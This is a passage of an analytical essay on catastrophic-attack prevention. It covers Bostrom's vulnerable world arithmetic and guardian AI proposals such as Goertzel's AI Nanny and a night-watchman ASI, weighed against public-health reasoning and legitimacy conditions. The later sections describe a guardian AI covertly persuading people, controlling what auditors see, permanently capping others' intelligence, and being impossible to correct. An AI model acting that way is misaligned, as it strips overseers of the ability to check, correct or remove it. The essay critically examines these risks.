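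For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about 2 (the leaders of the United States and Russia). For biotechnology, E could become far larger. Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had written five or more scientific papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the formula to them. If each had a 1 in a million chance per year of causing a plague that ended civilisation, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. If an attack also required a great deal of money, so that only 2,755 people or organisations could carry it out, the median would be 251 years.

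Halving E always doubles the median. With 90,000 people instead of 180,000, the median would be 7.7 years. The risk in the first year would fall from about 16% to 9%, but the risk over a century would stay above 99.9%. How effective the reduction looks therefore depends on the period chosen. The same problem arises in medicine, because everyone eventually dies and preventing a heart attack only postpones death. A few extra years could matter a great deal to a civilisation if it used them to develop vaccines and other defences, as Sotos recommends.

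The inputs are much less reliable than the formula. Sotos acknowledges that far fewer than 180,000 people actually engineer organisms, and the 1 in a million probability is an assumption. The model also treats every attack as fatal to civilisation, so it doesn't allow for people learning from failed attacks.

### Bostrom's estimate

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, makes the best-known argument against relying on changes in attitude. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball.

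Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would devastate civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He thinks they plausibly make up more than 1 in a million people. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of half the world's economic output for over a decade.

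He then estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from technologies of this kind by perhaps 5% or 10%. The reduction is small because the destructiveness of a new technology is uncertain. If it let an average person kill at least a million people, he argues, it might be roughly as likely to let that person kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is equally uncertain, and halving the residual helps only if that number lies between the residual's old and new sizes.

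Bostrom gives no formula, but a simple one reproduces his figures. Suppose that the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall in any of K successive powers of ten, such as 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. Each power of ten then carries a probability of 1/K. Halving the residual moves it down by the logarithm of 2, or about 0.30 of a power of ten. As long as the residual stays within the range, the probability of devastation falls by

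0.30 ÷ K

This is 10 percentage points if K is 3 and 5 points if K is 6.

Bostrom's figures are shares of the risk, which are the same as percentage points only if the risk starts near 100%. From a starting risk of 50%, a fall of 10 points removes a fifth of it. If the range begins at a single attacker, the share removed depends only on the size of the residual:

| People in the residual | Share of the risk removed by halving it |
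|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 8,000 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

On this reading, Bostrom's 5% to 10% fits a residual of 1,000 to 1 million people, a range that includes the 8,000 implied by a rate of 1 in a million. The shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would remove about 6% of the risk.

The result is much the same when one success is enough but nobody knows how hard it is to succeed. Suppose that each of the 8,000 people has a chance of success between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10, with every tenfold range equally likely. The overall risk is then about 53%, and halving the number of people lowers it to 48%. In some cases halving the number nearly halves the risk, but in many others an attack is either almost certain anyway or very unlikely to begin with.

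The estimate therefore depends on current uncertainty about how hard an attack would be. The benefit of halving the residual could be close to 50% if research showed that an attack was very hard, or almost nothing if research showed that it was easy.

A 5% reduction may also be well worth having. If a technology of this kind would otherwise be certain to kill 1.2 billion people, lowering the probability by 5 points would save 60 million lives on average. Bostrom claims that changing attitudes would not make civilisation safe, but it could still be worth the cost.

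His threshold also leaves out some benefits. Suppose 8,000 attackers each killed 100,000 people. The 800 million deaths would be 10% of the world's population, too few to count as devastation. Halving the number of attackers would save 400 million people without changing the risk of devastation.

### Where a small group has the means

Bostrom makes an exception for the first years of a dangerous technology, when only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory might be able to use it. Screening applicants for those jobs could reduce the risk considerably and gain time for other defences. The United States already vets people who work with the most dangerous germs, under rules that became more important after somebody posted anthrax to offices there in 2001.

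The arithmetic supports him. If 1 person in a million would attack, a group of 180,000 specialists would contain 0.18 such people on average, and the chance of it containing at least one would be about 16%. Screening out half of such people would reduce that chance to about 9%. This is a high-risk strategy that selects people by what they are able to do, so it does not require predicting which of eight billion people are dangerous. It stops working once the technology is easy enough for everyone else to use.

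### Are there thousands of such people?

Critics of such arguments doubt that so many people would attack, or that they could succeed. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, asks who would press a doomsday button if everyone had one. Anyone who wants human extinction must be willing to die and want everyone else dead. This excludes most governments and political terrorists, who want to change the world and live in it. Bostrom's residual includes more people, because someone could cause a billion deaths for money or revenge without wanting extinction.

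Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, accept that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to end humanity. But one person acting alone would find this extremely hard, and a group needs a shared ideology. They expect few ideologies to lead a group that far, and describe three of the most plausible: a belief that the world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, an extreme environmentalism that regards humans as a disease, and a philosophy that would end all life to end suffering. They judge the likelihood of terrorists causing such harm to be "extremely low" in the near to medium term.

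The usual example of a group with the motive and some of the means is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and killed 13 people. But Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, denies that the cult sought to destroy humanity, and says most experts doubt that amateurs will soon be able to make a germ that could do so. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine each year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters, which killed five people.

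That record is good evidence that few people have had both the skill and the desire to attack. It is weaker evidence about a future in which AI supplies the skill, because it shows little about how many unskilled people want to attack. Surveys do not provide that number either. In UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, nearly a third of 1,409 Americans said the world would end in their lifetime, but expecting that is very different from wanting to cause it.

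If the sceptics are right, the danger is smaller and the population strategy looks better. With 80 potential attackers instead of 8,000, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the risk would be 7.7%, and halving their number would nearly halve it. The case for drastic measures would also weaken.

### Can the number change?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković replies to Bostrom that the membership of the residual can change. Researchers can study what leads people to join it, and governments can act on the findings. He thinks totalitarianism is one important cause. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel can suggest a cause but is not evidence for it, so the idea still needs testing.

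Ćirković also warns of a vicious circle in which surveillance meant to stop attackers embitters people and creates more attackers. If heavy surveillance moved everyone on the normal curve a tenth of a standard deviation towards violence, the 8,000 would become about 13,000. The surveillance would then have to stop 39% of attacks just to offset the increase. Other influences could also move people towards violence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which violent fantasies about human extinction become popular, at first as a joke, and a sincere wish for extinction spreads.

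Bostrom mentions that a slightly kinder population might cooperate better and so agree more easily on stronger protection. But no change in attitudes would prevent accidents, and Torres thinks far more people could cause a catastrophe by mistake than would cause one on purpose.

### Ordinary violence is different

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the risk from deliberate misuse of AI by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds, and the harm from each success. Halving the number of attacks in this formula always halves the expected harm. This is reasonable for most violence, such as stabbings and shootings, because the harm from one attack does not make the next one harmless.

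Scotland had 56 homicides in 2025–26. Preventing half of them would have saved 28 people, even if the other half had still happened. A government can therefore make steady progress against ordinary violence with measures that often fail, and can reject an intrusive measure without risking catastrophe. Bostrom's reasoning supports nearly perfect prevention only for attacks so destructive that one, or a few, would devastate a society.

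## A guardian AI: would the public health argument justify intervening in all of society?

No police force has prevented any crime almost perfectly, let alone attacks that could devastate a society. Several writers have therefore proposed a guardian AI, far more capable than people, with standing authority to prevent catastrophic harm. Rose's work seems to offer a reason to make that authority very broad. If removing a cause is better than waiting for its effects, a guardian should perhaps change the society that produces attackers.

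### What a guardian would be allowed to do

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide, control a huge number of robots, and be connected to people's homes, factories and self-driving cars. Its purpose would be to delay the Singularity, a point at which technology, led by self-improving AI, changes too fast for people to control. Humanity would use the time to work out how to make the Singularity go well. The Nanny would have to hand over control within 200 years, to a more intelligent AI rather than to people.

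Besides stopping attacks, the Nanny would help to abolish disease, shortages of food and housing, and "involuntary human death". Murder and heart attacks both cause involuntary death, so its mandate would cover most of public health and much of criminal justice.

A 2024 proposal that uses the name "guardian AI" has a narrower purpose but gives the AI even more power. This guardian would deal only with existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Because one failure would be final, it would have to eliminate every such risk in advance, whatever the economic, political or moral consequences. It would monitor the whole world continuously and might steer particular people towards safer behaviour. To stay in charge, it would also permanently cap the intelligence of all other AIs and living beings, including humans.

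*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 blog post, proposes a much more limited guardian, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) named after the night-watchman state. Such a state protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The night watchman would stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, but would leave one-off murders to national governments. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would warn it that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the night watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

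Even this guardian has many duties. It would prevent or inspect rival superintelligences, block premature claims to outer space and stop countries from using extortion in negotiations. In the post's scenario, it is the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China, though the treaty might have to make an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

| | AI Nanny (2011) | Guardian AI (2024) | Night watchman (2025) |
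|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Delay dangerous technology, end disease and scarcity | Eliminate every existential risk | Prevent wars and mass killing |
| Surveillance | Worldwide | Worldwide and continuous | As little as the task allows |
| Ordinary murders | Within its mandate | Outside its purpose | Left to states |
| How its authority ends | It hands over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | No end date | The major powers agree to retire it |

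All three proposals depend on building a superhuman AI that reliably does what its makers intend. Goertzel thought this would be much easier for a Nanny than for an AI that keeps improving itself. *Nanny AI*, an online encyclopaedia entry by TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963, reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed, arguing that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the same problems. If they are right, the proposals fail regardless of the public health argument. The rest of the argument is worth considering only if we assume the guardian works as intended.

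### The argument for going upstream

Suppose that somebody plans to release an engineered germ in a city. A guardian could intervene at five points, each further upstream than the last:

1. Stop the act. The guardian catches the attacker on the day, but it has only minutes to spare and must succeed every time.
2. Stop the preparation. It intervenes weeks earlier, when the attacker is gathering equipment. This gives it more time, but it has to watch everyone who buys such equipment, and nearly all of them are doing honest research.
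3. Remove the means. It makes the ingredients harder to get and develops better vaccines, so it no longer has to tell attackers from researchers.
4. Remove the motive. Someone who still wants to kill may look for another weapon, so it tries to change what that person wants.
5. Change the conditions that produce the motive. If war, humiliation or isolation makes people want to kill, new attackers will keep appearing until those conditions change.

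Each step addresses a weakness in the one before. Rose made a similar complaint about the high-risk strategy, and wrote in the abstract of *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) that the first concern should always be to find and control the causes of incidence.

The best argument for upstream prevention is that it might require less surveillance and force. Governments took lead out of petrol without having to track impulsive children. Suppose that 10,000 people would attempt a catastrophic attack over a century. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, a guardian AI could miss no more than one attempt in a million. If better conditions cut the number of attempts to 100, it could miss one in 10,000 at the same level of risk. It could then leave many more homes unsearched and messages unread. People who care about liberty therefore have a reason to support early prevention.

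However, this benefit comes only if the guardian reduces its surveillance as the danger falls. Conditions change slowly. Lead, for example, took about 20 years to affect crime. As long as a single attack could be a catastrophe, the guardian would have to keep watching everyone, so people would live with both the surveillance and the social reform for at least a generation. The reform might also reduce the danger only slightly, since Bostrom estimated that halving the number of would-be attackers would remove only 5% or 10% of the risk.

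The five steps also require different kinds of power. Removing the means involves changing things such as vaccines and laboratory supplies, while removing the motive requires changing people's minds. Changing the conditions could involve families, schools, employers, churches and governments. Someone can accept checks on laboratory supplies without agreeing to let an AI run the schools. And because every condition has earlier causes, as with poverty and illness, the argument has no natural stopping point.

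The public health argument also becomes misleading if it combines the advantages of preventing two kinds of harm. Upstream measures can work well against ordinary violence, but ordinary violence hardly justifies putting the whole world under one authority. A threat to civilisation might justify it, but changing people's motives may help least against such a threat.

### Do Rose's conditions hold?

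Rose's case for acting on a whole population depends on several conditions, the first of which is that risk is widely spread. Violence mostly doesn't meet this condition, since 1% of Swedes accounted for 63% of convictions for violent crime, and people willing to kill millions must be far rarer. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* adds that the right strategy depends on how likely a programme is to achieve the reduction it aims for. A high-risk strategy can make use of concentrated risk only if somebody can identify the dangerous people in advance.

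Rose's case also assumes that individuals are hard to predict, but a guardian is supposed to predict them well. If it can, the case for changing all of society is weaker, because the guardian could concentrate on the few dangerous people. But it would have to watch everyone to find them. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would attempt mass murder, and that a guardian identified 80% of them. For half of the people it flagged to be real threats, it could wrongly flag only about 1 innocent person in 1.25 million. No existing method comes near that accuracy. Even a guardian that accurate would watch 625,000 people for each one it flagged.

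People accept universal screening in some cases. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* gives the example of testing newborn babies for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that doctors can manage with a special diet. The blood test takes a moment and the treatment protects the baby, whereas a guardian AI's surveillance would never end, and a person it flagged might lose their freedom for the sake of others.

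Better prediction therefore strengthens a guardian AI's case for watching everyone but weakens its case for changing everyone. With moderately good prediction, both might be useful, as they are for heart disease, but each would need to prevent enough additional harm to justify its own burden.

The public health argument also requires a known cause that somebody can remove. Refiners could take lead out of petrol, but nobody has found an equivalent cause of mass murder. Such attacks are also too rare for a guardian AI to test whether, say, a change in schooling prevents them. It would have to track something more common, such as hostile attitudes, and assume that the danger rose and fell with it. The clofibrate trial showed that such a marker can be misleading. A superhuman researcher might discover causes that people have missed, but until it did, it would have nothing to remove.

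A population measure also has to be very safe. If a guardian's policies caused one extra death per 100,000 people a year, they would kill 80,000 people a year worldwide. Rose's presumption of safety does not apply to a guardian, because a permanent superhuman supervisor would be a very unusual addition to human life.

A guardian AI would also be hard to test because, unlike an approved pill, it could change after the trial. If it improved itself, it would soon differ from the version people had tested. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) point out that one update to an AI model can alter what millions of people are exposed to, wherever they live. They compare short experiments on AI to studying diet by measuring a single meal.

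Decades without a catastrophe would not show that the guardian worked, either. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year without a guardian, the world would still have about a 60% chance of getting through 50 years safely, and a 13% chance of getting through the 200 years that Goertzel proposed. Researchers could compare Scotland with England to study Scotland's minimum alcohol price, but they would have no second world to compare with one under a guardian. The guardian could show people the weapons it had seized, which would be some evidence, but they would not know how many of the plots would have succeeded.

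The last condition is that the public can reverse the measure. Goertzel imagines a critic asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took over, when nobody could undo the mistake, and answers only "Oops." The night-watchman proposal allows changes only by consensus of the major powers, so any one of them could keep a bad guardian in place. By contrast, the expiry clause in Scotland's alcohol law ends the measure unless it is renewed.

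Ordinary violence meets more of these conditions, because attacks are common enough to count and governments can compare one region with another. But this also means governments can run and test prevention programmes themselves, as they did with vacant lots in Philadelphia. A guardian AI might suggest better programmes, but it would not need authority over society to suggest them.

### Could a guardian change people's minds?

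To remove motives for violence, a guardian would have to influence what people think. Current AI is very good at this in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and answered again. The table shows how much more their answers moved than those of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

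| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and could win cash prizes. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate to Save the Children.

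AI seems to be more persuasive than people because it supplies more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. People were poor at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

When the researchers questioned people again, typically after ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This was still larger than the human persuaders' effect, which was no longer detectable.

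These people knew they were taking part in a discussion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could do the same covertly during ordinary use. The researchers gave their own chatbot to 3,160 Americans, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot subtly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed it.

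On a simple measure of support for the policy, the covert campaign moved opinion by 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's and barely distinguishable from zero.

One reason is that users rarely raised topics that let the chatbot bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But people who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded than the others, so passing remarks may simply not be very persuasive. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

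Tiny shifts could still matter at the extreme. If willingness to commit mass murder follows a normal curve, lowering everyone's by 0.034 standard deviations would reduce 8,000 potential attackers to about 6,800. Lowering it by 0.36, the effect of the open conversation, would reduce them to about 1,300. These figures show how sensitive the extreme is, but they are not a forecast, because people hold weak opinions about basic income and neither study tried to dissuade anyone from murder.

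The result on covert persuasion is reassuring about today's chatbots, but much less so about a guardian. Velez and colleagues studied a restrained chatbot that waited for users to raise a suitable subject, whereas a guardian connected to every home and screen could raise the subject itself. They also expect that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by comparing a chatbot's answers over time, but a guardian with Goertzel's powers could control what the auditors saw, and its users could not switch to a competitor.

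Persuasion would also weaken one of the Nanny's main safeguards. Goertzel would strongly inhibit it from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. An AI that can change opinions could obey this rule by first persuading the majority. If people later voted to keep the guardian, nobody could be sure whether it had influenced their judgment.

### Personalised prevention and the causes it leaves alone

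A guardian that talked to eight billion people would reach the whole population, but it would not be a population strategy in Rose's sense. Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026), in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, illustrate why with AI programmes that help people to drink or smoke less. Such a programme might learn that a user lives in a poor neighbourhood with many places to buy alcohol. It could then give better advice, but it would treat a condition shared by the whole neighbourhood as one person's risk factor and leave the neighbourhood unchanged.

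They call the result the "algorithmic prevention paradox". As a programme gets better at addressing each individual, it moves further from the causes of incidence, such as the price and availability of alcohol. They also worry that visible successes with individuals will draw money away from measures that change those conditions, though they acknowledge that this is less certain than their main claim. They have not yet tested their predictions systematically.

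The argument is persuasive about chatbots, but AI can also affect people's surroundings. Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure to AI, such as asking a chatbot for advice, from ambient exposure, which reaches people who never use it. An algorithm may determine how long a patient waits in an emergency department or whether an insurer pays a claim, so changing it changes the conditions for everyone it affects. Dockweiler and colleagues say their claim would fail for a system that addressed users individually but could also alter the price or licensing of a substance.

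A guardian AI that can only watch people and talk to them would leave most causes of violence in place, so the upstream argument gives it little support. One that can set prices, allocate housing or redesign schools could act on those causes, but it would then be governing. The AI Nanny's mandate to end scarcity would require that kind of power.

### Preventing more harm and having the right to rule

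A guardian AI that passed every practical test and prevented more harm than any alternative would still need permission to rule. The political philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that someone who knows best is entitled to be the boss. A doctor may know better than a patient what the patient should eat, but has no right to force the patient to eat it.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) sets out six conditions for legitimate authority and applies them to an imagined superintelligence. Rost chooses a favourable case, in which the AI tries to do its job, has power only over certain matters, and needs people to renew its authority at regular intervals. Even so, the AI has trouble meeting each condition.

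| Condition | What it requires | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can understand and assess the reasons for its decisions | Its reasoning may be beyond human understanding |
| Accountability | Overseers can demand explanations and impose penalties | They may be unable to judge the explanations |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | It must accept limits that it could overcome |
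| Non-domination | People can effectively challenge its power | Its superior abilities give it power that nobody can check |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government cannot | It may do nearly everything better than they do |
| Resilience | Society still functions if it fails | Too much depends on one system |

Rost thinks technical progress might solve the problems of accountability and corrigibility, and better institutions might solve those of subsidiarity and resilience. The problems of legitimacy and non-domination are deeper because existing political theories assume that rulers and citizens have roughly comparable minds.

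Most politicians know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a new one. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. With a superintelligence, several checks would fail at once, because they all depend on people being able to judge what it is doing.

Limits on a guardian's authority might not last either. Rost describes three ways they could fail, and the night watchman's exclusion of ordinary murders can illustrate them. Parliaments that had seen it stop terrorists might vote to extend its authority to gun crime. It might act without permission during a wave of killings and receive permission afterwards. Or the boundary might prove too vague, since a genocide consists of murders and somebody has to decide how many murders make a genocide. Expanding its authority by vote would be democratic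 at every stage, but could still leave elected governments with little to do.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders can object that these conditions are too strict. They come from democratic theory, so a ruler unlike any human could be expected to fail them, and Rost accepts that existing institutions do not meet all six perfectly. Defenders could instead judge an authority by its results. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People have excellent reasons to avoid extinction, and they can benefit from a guardian's methods without understanding them.

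Rost considers the appeal to results the strongest case for rule by AI. But people would need to check the results independently, and a superintelligence could anticipate and influence the measures they used. It might even be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured what people cared about.

Another good reply is that Rose's paradox disappears when a catastrophe would kill everyone. If a guardian lowered the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points, each person's chance of dying that way would also fall by 5 points. On the assumptions used for seat belts, constant monitoring for 60 years is worth its burden to each person if it saves at least 1 in 33 people, or about 3%. A guardian that achieved a 5-point reduction over that period would meet that threshold.

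The same calculation counts against using a guardian to prevent ordinary violence. At the homicide rate of England and Wales, about 1 person in 1,700 is killed over 60 years, so constant monitoring would not be worth its burden even if it prevented every homicide. The calculation for extinction also requires knowing how large the risk is. If the guardian is people's only source for that figure, they cannot use it to decide whether they need a guardian.

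Goertzel's main defence is that the alternatives may be worse. He calls the Nanny "odious" himself, but says government is odious too and people apparently need it. He asks his critics for a less odious plan that is still moderately realistic. This is a fair challenge, because people who reject a guardian still have to say how they would stop a catastrophic attack. Rejecting one also wouldn't leave everybody free from domination, since the leaders of nuclear powers can already kill millions of people who have no say over them.

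But the comparison with government also supports Goertzel's critics. Citizens can vote a government out or overthrow it, and they have usually been able to flee to a neighbouring country, but a worldwide guardian would leave them nowhere to flee. One version of his proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, even considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity "eternally".

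A narrower design would answer some of these objections. One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* pointed out that a human inspector who searches a laboratory for weapons cannot forget what else is there. An AI inspector could report only on weapons and then have its memory wiped. Another commenter replied that people would not trust a promise to search only for weapons, and that governments would be tempted to use such searches for other purposes once they became normal. A third suggested separate night watchmen for different regions, with people free to move between regions, so that a mistake by one watchman would not affect everybody. But this would weaken protection against a germ, which can spread from the least careful region to all the others.

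These replies make a reasonable case for a guardian that controls the means of mass killing, if people can build one they can correct. But they do not support one that reshapes motives and living conditions across society, where the causes are less certain and the guardian would need much more power. That work could stay with elected governments, and an AI could help by studying what makes people violent and publishing its findings for others to check.

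Even an AI that only gave advice could have too much influence if it argued better than every human opponent. One possible safeguard is to limit how much and how fast it writes. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.
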